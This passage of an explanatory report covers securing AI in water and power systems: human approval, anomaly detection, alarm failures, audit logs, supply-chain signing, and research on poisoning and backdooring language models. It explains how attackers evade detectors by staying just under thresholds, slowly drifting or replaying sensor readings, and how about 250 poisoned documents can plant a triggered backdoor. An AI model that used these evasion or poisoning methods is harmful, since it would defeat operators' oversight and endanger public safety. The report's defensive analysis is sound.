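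Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure". Waymo blames the scale of the outage more than itself, but its own account supports Koopman's reading because it describes a bottleneck in answering requests. Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell.

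Koopman also explained that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. If hundreds stop in a city without traffic lights, they can block the roads that emergency services need. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also took down mobile networks. Cars need a network to receive remote help, so the event that makes them ask for it may also prevent them from getting it.

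Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it gives the AI more authority in an emergency. The alternatives are to keep more staff on call or to give cars a safer way to wait. Both cost money every day, though they are needed on only a few days.

The same arithmetic applies to waterworks. Suppose 40 plants buy the same AI and rely on the vendor's four specialists to diagnose it. A bad update makes all 40 overdose their water at once. Each diagnosis takes 15 minutes, so the specialists finish the last one after two and a half hours. Each plant has two hours, and noticing the problem, getting remote access and acting take 55 minutes of that. This leaves 65 minutes for waiting and diagnosis, so 16 plants get their answer in time and 24 do not. If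 the vendor has only practised with one customer at a time, its record of 15-minute answers may be accurate, but it can't be used to predict how long plants would wait when all 40 need help at once.

### Is human approval essential or nominal?

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on human approval of an AI's decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen want people to approve high-consequence decisions because infrastructure crises regularly go beyond anything in an AI's training data, and because people are better at interpreting context, weighing values and seeing a problem in a new way. They acknowledge that stress and too much information also impair human judgement, and they recommend simulation and exercises to prepare people for those conditions.

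Mitchell and colleagues reply that assigning someone to oversee an AI agent does not guarantee oversight. The supervisor has to follow the agent's plans, tools and long records of its reasoning, all produced faster than anyone can read, while doing their own work. After enough requests for approval, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Thapa and colleagues worry about decisions made at machine speed, which can leave even an alert supervisor no time to step in.

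But neither group wants to abolish human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues call it critical, because agents can make damaging and irreversible mistakes that prior testing won't reveal. They want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and help supervisors regain their awareness of the situation. They want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Sharma and Pursiainen, for their part, don't ask for approval in jobs such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether an approval step, as operators typically build it today, should count as a safeguard.

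Whether people can override the AI in time depends on the decision. If an AI at a waterworks proposes draining the tower for maintenance, staff have hours to consider it, can read the level from a gauge on the tower, and can refuse without causing harm. Their approval is then a valuable safeguard. It adds little protection when they must approve a new chemical dose every five minutes, based on a reading that the AI's attacker may also control. Laws may require human oversight in both cases, but that doesn't make it effective.

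Approval also needs a rule for what happens after staff refuse a command. If staff have the intensive-care doctors' 83% chance of stopping a harmful command, which is generous for a subtle attack, one attempt succeeds 17% of the time. If they let the AI keep sending commands after a refusal, and each attempt has the same chance, an attacker who tries four times has a 53% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the AI's permission to send commands after the first refusal, until someone has found the cause, keeps the attacker's chance at 17%.

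## How does an operator know that the AI is failing or under attack?

The waterworks' time budget allowed staff 20 minutes to notice rising chlorine, assuming the sensor was accurate. Monitoring has to replace that guess with an alarm that comes early enough for staff to act and doesn't depend on readings the attacker can falsify. It also has to avoid false alarms, which is often harder.

CISA advises operators to make an inventory of their AI components, including anything that relies on them, and to monitor what goes in and what comes out. At the waterworks, staff or software could watch six things:

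| What to watch | Sign of trouble | How a careful attacker avoids the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the AI | A reading outside its usual range, or one that stops varying | Changes the reading slowly, or replays old readings |
| The AI's outputs | A dose unlike those it chose before in similar water | Stays within the usual range |
| Model version and settings | The model file's fingerprint differs from the approved one | Poisons the model before the operator approves it |
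| The AI account's permissions | A login from another machine, or an attempt to change a PLC program | Sends only permitted commands, from the AI server |
| The physical process | The water doesn't respond to the dose as expected | Falsifies readings to match the expected response |
| The monitor itself | It stops reporting | Makes a dead monitor look alive |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A machine other than the AI server should calculate it, because an attacker who controls the server can make it report the expected fingerprint even if the model has been altered or replaced.

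Version and permission checks are easy to run and rarely raise false alarms. But the attacker in the waterworks' threat description already controls the AI server and its account, and can do harm with permitted commands. Detecting that attacker depends mostly on checking the readings and the physical process.

### Drift and the changing idea of normal

Drift is a gradual change in the data or the plant that makes a model less accurate. A pump wears out, for example, or the river gets warmer. A typical detector predicts each reading from recent ones and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. It raises an alarm if the residual is unusually large compared with those from a period of normal operation, known as the reference.

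A detector's reference for normal behavior can go out of date quickly. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined the residuals of five detectors on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security experiments. They set a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. For four of the detectors, 78% to 80% of later normal readings also exceeded it. For the fifth, which derives explicit models of the process, 1.3% did. Operators can't use an alarm to identify attacks if it sounds most of the time during normal operation, even if it also sounds during every attack.

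Regularly updating the reference to remedy this can make attacks harder to detect. Shi and colleagues tested 15 combinations of detector and dataset, recalculating the reference every hour from a 12-hour window and pausing when alarms were frequent. Updating made attacks harder to distinguish from normal operation in 11 combinations and easier in four. One reason is that data from a long attack can enter the reference, and the detector then treats it as normal.

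An attacker can avoid setting off an alarm by changing a sensor's readings slowly. Suppose the waterworks' monitor tracks the ratio of the chlorine reading to the dose, accepts any change under 5% a day, and uses each day's ratio as the next day's reference. The attacker makes the sensor read 4.9% lower each day, and the AI raises the dose to compensate. After 28 days, the sensor shows less than a quarter of the true concentration. With the original pump, the water is then above 4 milligrams per litre, and no alarm has sounded. A second, fixed reference with a 20% tolerance would raise the alarm on day five. It would also raise some false alarms as the seasons change, but operators can check each one in minutes with a hand-held chlorine test.

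### Checking readings against physics

A physical model doesn't have to learn what is normal from recent data. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use a tank as an example. The water level one second from now should be

h(next) = h + (Q_in − Q_out) ÷ A

where h is the present level, Q_in and Q_out are the volumes flowing in and out during that second, and A is the area of the tank's base. The monitor compares the predicted level with the measured one, and the size of the difference is the residual r. It can then apply one of two tests:

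- **A one-off test** raises an alarm whenever r exceeds a threshold.
- **A cumulative test**, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total S. At each step it adds r, subtracts a small allowance δ for ordinary noise, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

The model predicts that the chlorine concentration in the waterworks' tank will rise by (u − C) ÷ 300 in the next minute, since water spends an average of 300 minutes in the tank. Here u is still the concentration of the water entering after dosing, but C is now the sensor's latest reading. If an attacker commands full dose (u = 10) and freezes the reading at 1, the model predicts a rise of (10 − 1) ÷ 300 = 0.03 each minute. The reading doesn't change, so the residual is 0.03 every minute.

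A one-off test with a threshold of 0.05 never raises an alarm, although the water passes the safe limit in two hours. A cumulative test with an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.2 adds 0.025 to its total each minute and raises an alarm in the ninth minute, when the true concentration is about 1.3. Both tests require a measurement of the real dose, which the monitor should take from a flow meter on the chlorine line and not from the AI server.

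That attacker was careless, but Urbina and colleagues assume one who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by definition, so it can't be used to compare detectors. They propose instead measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the process, and plotting this against the average time between false alarms.

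The first of these is easy to calculate for the chlorine tank. Let g be the gap between the true concentration and the displayed one. Each minute, an attacker facing the cumulative test can add δ to the gap without increasing the running total, and the flow through the tank removes g ÷ 300, so the gap levels off at 300δ. The attacker can add at most another 0.2 by letting the running total rise to the threshold.

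| Test | Largest gap an attacker can hide (mg/l) | True chlorine when the display shows 1 (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, threshold 0.05 | Limited only by the pump | Up to 10 |
| Cumulative, δ = 0.01 | 3.2 | Up to 4.2 |
| Cumulative, δ = 0.005 | 1.7 | Up to 2.7 |

Halving the allowance keeps the water below 4 even against an attacker the monitor never detects. But a noisy sensor would then set off more false alarms, and the operator can find out how many only by running the test on its own plant's data.

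Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in a room-sized water treatment testbed. They tried to overflow a tank with 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The one-off test could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented it with a false alarm every 170 minutes, which they consider tolerable. But that is more than eight false alarms a day for a single tank, and they estimated the rate from only eight hours of normal operation.

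Their results for acidity were less encouraging. A linear model with a cumulative test had caught every attack in their early trials. But an attacker who adapted to the test needed less than three minutes to push the water below pH 5, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. Their best nonlinear model delayed this to over five minutes but couldn't prevent it.

Attack detectors for power grids have similar weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes how an attacker can delay a cumulative test's alarm by switching the attack on and off, because the test's total falls during each pause. A strict limit on false alarms also helps the attacker, because it forces the operator to raise the alarm threshold.

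*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) suggests warning staff when a stealthy attack could succeed, instead of waiting to detect one. The warnings are based on whether such an attack is feasible and how close the process is to an unsafe state. In simulations, they came well before an attack could cause damage. At the waterworks, where an attack could hide a gap of up to 1.7 between the displayed and true values, staff would get a warning whenever the display passed 2.3, because the true value could then be 4.

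### Sensors the AI does not use

A cross-check compares a reading with another measurement of the same thing. CISA recommends using alternative sensors where an AI actively changes how a plant is controlled. The waterworks could put an extra chlorine sensor at the tank outlet and wire it to a separate alarm that neither the AI server nor the PLCs can reach. If the alarm sounds when the two sensors differ by 0.3, an attacker who controls only one of them can hide an error of at most 0.3. That limit is much tighter than the physical model's, but the check fails if the attacker takes over a network switch that carries both sensors' readings.

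The check is harder to fool if staff measure something other than chlorine concentration, such as the weight of the chlorine supply. At the normal dose the plant uses 1.9 kilograms a day, but keeping the water at 2.7 milligrams per litre takes 5.2 kilograms. By the next morning, a bathroom scale would therefore show the extra chlorine used by the attacker who satisfied the cumulative test. Dirty water also uses up chlorine, so high use is a reason to test the water by hand rather than proof of an attack.

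The electrical noise in a sensor's signal can also help identify the sensor. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, reports that software recognised individual sensors from their noise with more than 90% accuracy on SWaT and WADI, a water distribution testbed. The software also caught attacks on SWaT designed to evade statistical detectors. Those attackers were trying to fool a different type of detector, so the result is weak evidence that the software would catch an attacker who also imitates the noise.

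### What the testbed scores measure

Many published results come from SWaT. Its dataset records 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025). Researchers usually report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacked readings that the detector flags).

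*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that its detector had an F1 of 0.832 and a recall of 0.766 on SWaT, so it missed nearly a quarter of the attacked readings. On WADI, its F1 was only 0.615. Three of the 15 attacks in WADI are smaller than the normal noise in the process, which limits any detector that learns only from normal data.

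Some much higher scores come from a different way of counting called "point adjustment", which gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. In the comparisons in *SRLR*, this raised one detector's F1 from 0.75 to 0.99. A detector that notices an hour-long attack only in its last second gets full credit, even though the harm may be done by then. Point adjustment is still defensible if the only question is whether staff would eventually find out about the attack.

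Evidence from power systems is more limited. *SRLR* reports F1 scores of about 0.98 and 0.99, without point adjustment, for two neural networks that detect attacks on a grid's frequency control system.

A recorded dataset can't show how a detector would do against an adaptive attacker, because its attacks were fixed years before the detector was built. It also contains far more attacks than a real plant would see. About 12% of SWaT's test readings come from attacks, and the test set in *PhaseNet++* (2026) has 546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) reports that research relies heavily on a few public datasets, each covering one testbed and particular attacks.

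Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested directly whether results carry over to a real facility. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, applied the same types of simulated attack to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The 11 detectors included classical statistical methods and neural networks. Each had a limit of 0.1% false alarms, which means about three a day for a detector that checks every 30 seconds. The table gives the share of attacked readings that the best detector of each type flagged:

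| Attack | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Real facility, classical | Real facility, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop made unstable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural networks almost completely failed on the real data. The classical methods did much better, with perfect scores on seven of the nine attacks, but their score for oscillating flow fell from 1.00 to 0.06. An operator could not have predicted either failure from a supplier's simulator results.

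Blakely compared two different processes, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the gap. The real facility also ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change over. None of the attacks adapted to the detectors, so even the perfect scores are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against a careful attacker.

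Replayed readings escaped detection because they are real readings from a normal day. Staff at the waterworks could check for a replay by changing the dose at an unannounced time. Doubling the dose for an hour should raise the chlorine reading from 1 to about 1.18, while a replayed reading would stay at 1. An attacker who can see the dose and calculate the response could still fake the rise, so the outlet sensor remains the stronger check.

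### Why most alarms are false

CISA tells operators to compare their expected false alarms with how often real problems occur. A detector can look excellent on paper and still fail this comparison. Suppose the waterworks' detector checks the plant every minute, catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector produces

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

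If the plant suffers one attack a year, and the detector has one chance to catch it, the probability that any given alarm is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 526) ≈ 0.2%

Staff would investigate about ten false alarms a week and could easily start to ignore them, as people do when they get too many approval requests.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps enormously if they are fully independent. Both give a false alarm in the same minute with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or about once every two years. Both catch an attack with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. An alarm is then real with probability

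0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.53) ≈ 65%

The detectors lose most of this gain if they share a sensor. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from glitches in that sensor, the detectors agree on a false alarm about 53 times a year, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 65% to 1.8%. An attacker who falsifies the sensor may also silence both detectors at once.

Detectors with separate sensors can still miss the same problems if they measure the same kind of change. One of Blakely's detectors measured how fast readings changed. It did no better than chance when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, and it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one. Detectors that measured the level of the readings caught the frozen sensor easily. An operator that wants two independent detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things. Requiring both to agree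 before responding would miss any attack that only one can detect, so the operator could run a quick check when either raises an alarm and reserve drastic action for when both do.

### When the alarm system fails silently

Staff tend to assume that nothing is wrong when they see no alarms. On 14 August 2003, staff at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, saw no new alarms after about 2:14 pm because their alarm software had stalled. According to the US–Canadian task force that investigated, nothing on their screens showed this. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff knew about the server failures and worked on them, but did not tell the control room that alarms might be missing.

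From about 3:05 pm, major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Control-room staff received no alarms about them and did not recognise the danger in time, even when people outside the company phoned to report problems. Shortly after 4 pm the failures spread across the region, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. No attacker or AI was involved. Overgrown trees and poor coordination also contributed, but a working alarm would have given staff about an hour to respond.

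A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate device raises an alarm if the signal stops. A heartbeat might not have helped FirstEnergy if another part of the software had kept sending it while the alarm program was stalled. Testing the whole path from the reading to the alarm display is safer. Every 15 minutes, a small device at the waterworks could feed the monitor a clearly marked test reading of 5 milligrams per litre and check that an alarm appears on the control-room display. If none appeared, the device would turn on a lamp that it powers itself.

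An attacker who has taken over the monitor could let test readings through and suppress real ones. The device should vary the times and values of its test readings so that the monitor can't distinguish them from real ones. Only the device and the display should store the list of alarms to expect. The tests need to be frequent, because the plant has only two hours between a full dose and the safe limit, and a weekly test could leave staff without alarms for days.

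### From the alarm to a safe plant

Fast, accurate detection is useful only if it helps staff contain the problem in time. Thapa and colleagues point out that research usually measures a detector's accuracy or running time, while an operator needs to know how long it takes to get from detection to containment. A fast detector can do badly on this measure if its alarms are vague or usually false.

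Suppose one detector at the waterworks raises an alarm after 2 minutes that reports only an "anomaly", and staff need 40 minutes to find the cause. The cumulative test takes 9 minutes to raise an alarm, but its alarm shows that the chlorine reading doesn't match the dose, so staff need only 5 minutes to confirm the problem. If someone then needs 60 minutes to drive to the plant and 5 to act, the first detector leads to action after 107 minutes and the cumulative test after 79. The plant reaches its limit after about 120 minutes.

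The waterworks can save much more time by having the alarm switch the PLC to the fixed dose automatically. This is practical even with many false alarms, because the fixed dose is harmless for an hour. With 526 false alarms a year and an hour's suspension after each, the AI would be off 6% of the time. An attacker who set off alarms on purpose would only add hours at a safe dose. A grid operator couldn't disconnect a power station 526 times a year, so it would need far fewer false alarms before it could automate the response.

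An operator can measure detection-to-containment time with an unannounced drill that starts with a harmless false reading and ends when staff confirm the plant's state on an independent instrument. The slowest drill is more informative than the average because an attacker can choose to strike at night or on a holiday.

### Records that can explain a decision

After an alarm, staff have to find out whether the AI made a mistake, received false data or had nothing to do with the problem. Many may be unable to. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities can't retrace an AI system's decisions, though this is one person's judgement, not a survey result.

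Saving the AI's commands is not enough. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, notes that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as on the model, which may itself give varying answers. CISA recommends recording timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from those of ordinary users and machines. For one dose decision at the waterworks, the log could contain:

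| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, from the plant's own clock | 14:05:00 |
| Inputs, with the source of each | Chlorine 0.98 mg/l from sensor 1; flow 80 m³/h |
| Model and configuration | Fingerprint of the model file; permitted dose 0.5 to 3 mg/l |
| Identity | The AI's own account, which no person uses |
| Output | Set dose to 1.05 mg/l |
| Treatment of the command | Control server accepted it unchanged; no human approval required |
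| Plant's response | Chlorine-line flow meter shows 84 g/h |

The log of a language-model assistant also needs to include the full request, the documents the assistant retrieved, every tool it used and its original answer, because a second run may not produce the same answer.

The AI server can't be the only source of these records, because an attacker who controls it can write false ones. The control server should separately record each command it receives, and both servers should send their logs to a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let them alter or delete old ones. The records need little storage. If the AI makes a decision every five minutes, a year's 105,120 decisions take up about a gigabyte at 10 kilobytes each.

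If the operator uses AI to sort security alerts, it also needs a record of what the AI dismissed. An opinion article in Utility Dive gives the example of a tool that reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, and argues that most utilities couldn't explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. Any attack that the tool mistook for harmless activity would be among those. Staff can check a random sample of dismissed events each week. They can also test the decision log by picking a command from last month and trying to explain it without the vendor's help.

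## How can an operator trust the models, data and software it buys?

The fingerprint in the waterworks' decision log shows which model chose a dose, but not whether the operator should have installed that model. The model came from a vendor, which has its own suppliers. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, from data sources and labelling to cloud providers and update channels.

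Suppose the waterworks' AI product contains two models. A small dosing model, trained on plant readings, sets the chlorine dose and the pump schedule. A language model explains these decisions to staff. The vendor downloaded the language model from another company and fine-tuned it, which means training it further, in this case on manuals and incident reports.

### From training data to the plant

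| Step | What someone could alter | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sensor readings, labels or web pages | Fingerprints taken when the data was collected; comparison with the plant's own archive |
| Base model | The downloaded file, or a lookalike with a similar name | The original developer's signature |
| Fine-tuning | Examples from a contractor or another customer's plant | A record of exactly which data and base model went in; a repeat of the training |
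| Libraries | The code that runs the model | A list of components, checked against known flaws |
| Hosting | The model or its settings on the vendor's servers | The same test questions every day; the vendor's change log |
| Integration | Units, sensor connections, permissions | Tests on a spare PLC |
| Updates | Any of the above | A signature, comparison with the previous version, a staged release |

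An operator can run its own checks on integration and updates, but for the training data and base model it mostly relies on the vendor's word, and the vendor may be relying on someone else's. A hosted model is harder to check because the operator has no file to examine. Daily test questions would reveal a careless change, but an attacker who recognises the questions can make the model answer them correctly.

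### What a signature proves

Engineers call a file's fingerprint a hash. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and a change of one digit in the file changes about 60 of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Signing uses the hash as follows:

1. The vendor calculates the hash of the model file.
2. It writes a short statement, such as "version 8 has this hash". A fuller statement, called a build record or provenance, also gives the hashes of the source code, training data and base model, and identifies the machine that put them together.
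3. It signs the statement with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't create one.
4. Before loading the model, a machine at the plant verifies the signature, recalculates the hash and compares it with the statement. If anything differs, it refuses the file.

The operator has to check the signature before loading the file, because some model formats can contain code that runs as soon as software opens it. The supplier should also send the public key separately from the update, perhaps on paper with the contract. Otherwise an attacker could replace the file, the signature and the key together.

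A valid signature proves that the statement came from someone with the vendor's key, and a matching hash proves that the file has not changed since. Neither is evidence that the model behaves safely. Similarly, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) explains that a signature on a list of components assures buyers that they have the list its author created, but that they need other checks to find out whether the list is accurate and complete.

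SolarWinds, a US software company, signed malicious code and sent it to its customers in 2020. Intruders had broken into the system that built Orion, its network-management product. Their program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and put the original back afterwards, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers installed the signed software. The intruders used it to get further into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies before the security company FireEye discovered the code that December, about nine months after its first release.

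Sometimes the attacker is a legitimate signer. The policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) cites the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Investigators traced the attack to one contributor to the project, who is still anonymous.

If a separate machine had repeated SolarWinds' build from the original source, the two results would not have matched. Doing the same check on a large language model is much harder, because retraining is expensive and tiny numerical differences usually produce a different file. The check is more practical for the dosing model. If that model is a random forest, one of the standard methods K-water uses, the vendor can fix the random choices, retrain it on another machine and normally get an identical file within minutes. The operator could reasonably ask for this. It would expose tampering between the data and the finished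 model, but it would miss poisoned data, which would produce the same poisoned model both times.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad documents lose their effect in a huge dataset. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase, known as the trigger.

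The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data.

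Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a plant's assistant recommend a dangerous dose, which is a more complex behaviour than producing gibberish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another simple behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether behaviour planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

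A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the original training text of three models so that each would issue an attacker's command when a request mentioned a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The hidden behaviour survived, and it was stronger in larger models. In 32 attempts per request, the smallest model issued the command at least once for 13% of test requests, the middle one for 52% and the largest, which had 4 billion parameters, for 93%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the largest model did so for only about 10%.

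Hu and colleagues used about 240 times as much poisoned text in these tests as Souly's 250 documents contained. But the largest model still sometimes issued the command when they cut the poisoned text to roughly the amount in those documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. The poison changed which of two named things a model preferred. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because ordinary examples can correct a general preference but never contain a secret trigger, so they don't train the triggered behaviour away.

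*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data can make data poisoning more effective. One model never learned the hidden behaviour, answering someone called Michael in German, from 15,000 poisoned examples alone. In runs that mixed 1,500 poisoned examples with clean ones, the behaviour peaked at between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Poisoning still required a minimum number of examples. With 100,000 clean examples, another model stopped showing the behaviour when the poisoned ones fell from 500 to 400. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison also depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

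So 250 is not a universal threshold, but a low percentage of suspect data is poor reassurance. Suppose 40 plants each contribute 5,000 examples when the vendor fine-tunes its language model. An attacker who controls one plant's records controls 5,000 examples, even though 97.5% of the total are clean. The numbers in these studies apply to language models, not to the dosing model, which learns from plant readings in a different way.

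### Finding hidden behaviour

Ordinary acceptance tests are nearly useless for detecting a hidden trigger. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when requests did not contain the trigger.

Specialised scanners do much better. In February 2026, Microsoft announced one for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models that had been taught one fixed response and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger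 for most, but not all, of six models whose hidden behaviour was to write insecure code, which varies from case to case.

Missing 5 of 41 poisoned models is a miss rate of 12%. If an operator thought there was a 1% chance that a model was poisoned, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 0.12%, provided the poison was of the type in the test. There is less evidence about false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can also try different poisons until one passes. If a vendor hosts the model, the operator can't scan it because it doesn't have the file.

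Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, which separated imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not remove it. In both cases, researchers were studying models with known hidden behaviours, which is much easier than checking a purchased model that may have none.

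A scanner may also produce a warning that nobody can confirm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that turned hostile when a prompt began with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The phrases its method ranked highest, such as "you are now deployed", were close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. An operator with a result like this could reject the model but would struggle to prove to the vendor that anything was wrong.

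Small models allow stronger checks. If the dosing model uses four readings, staff can try 50 values of each in every combination. That is 6.25 million cases, which take about ten minutes to run at 10,000 a second. With 12 readings, the same search would take more than 700 million years. If the model is a random forest, an engineer can find a maximum dose without this search. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and each tree can give only the answers stored in its file. Averaging the highest stored answer from each tree therefore gives a dose that the model cannot exceed, whatever the readings. A dose below that maximum may still be wrong for the water.

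### What a bill of materials contains

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. It is most useful when someone discovers a poisoned dataset or a flawed library, because an operator with a good list can check whether its plant is affected. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice for water utilities, adds that a bill of materials for AI can show which outside services a system depends on and how it uses data.

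In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list for AI systems with about 50 items in seven groups, including hashes of models and datasets, the source of the data, and the earlier model each model is derived from. Friedman and Leiserson then criticised the list as too open-ended to serve as a minimum and proposed a smaller starting set. In July, CISA and 17 partner organisations in the United States and other countries updated the general list for all software but added no fields for AI.

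| | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Friedman and Leiserson | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems, in addition to the general software list | Models and datasets, in addition to a full software list | All software |
| Model identity | Name, version, producer, hash | Name, version, supplier, hash or equivalent | Same fields as any other component |
| Training data | Hash, origin, collection, processing | Name, supplier, hash or equivalent; origin where possible | No specific fields |
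| Missing information | "Unknown" for some items | Recorded as a known unknown | Marked as either unknown or withheld |
| Status | Voluntary | Proposal | Creates no new requirements |

For software to read such lists automatically, vendors need a common format. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets. But Friedman and Leiserson find no agreement yet on which details every vendor should provide.

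The G7 group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy in its list but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it through safety rules. This is a serious omission for a plant, because what the AI is allowed to do matters more to safety than the type of model. The operator should add the level of autonomy to its own copy of the list, since it knows best whether the AI can operate a pump.

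CISA's distinction between "unknown" and "withheld" is useful because a vendor could show an examiner the origin of its training data if it had withheld it, but not if it didn't know it. CISA also expects a new list with every software version, so an operator can compare two lists and see what changed.

No list can establish how a model will behave. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that their list can't capture a system's behaviour at a particular moment, especially when the system uses outside tools and data. A bill of materials for the compromised Orion release could have been complete and correctly signed without helping anyone find the malicious code, because that code was inside a component the list would have named.

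### Contract terms that produce evidence

After signing a contract, an operator has little leverage to get evidence it forgot to ask for. CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology recommends several contract terms, including details of every AI feature, a bill of materials, and disclosure of where the vendor hosts its models. Its advice on vendor contracts doesn't mention advance notice of model changes or access to old versions, but an operator needs both to test an update properly. The time limits below are invented.

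| Contract term | Evidence the operator gets |
|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of any change to a model, its data or its settings | A dated description to compare with the files that arrive |
| Operation on site without the vendor's cloud | A week-long drill with the vendor's connection unplugged |
| Switches for AI features that the operator controls | A test in which staff turn a feature off and confirm that its commands stop |
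| Access for testing, including simulated attacks | Results from the operator's own testers |
| Notice within 24 hours of a security incident or of signs that the AI gives unsafe advice | Dates that show when the vendor knew and when it told customers |
| The last three versions, installable without the vendor's help | A timed return to an earlier version |

A contractual right to test a supplier's product lets the operator gather evidence of its security, which a clause such as "The supplier shall maintain appropriate security" does not. Some vendors' standard terms forbid customers to test their products or to share what they find, so the contract should also let the operator pass results to other customers and to the authorities.

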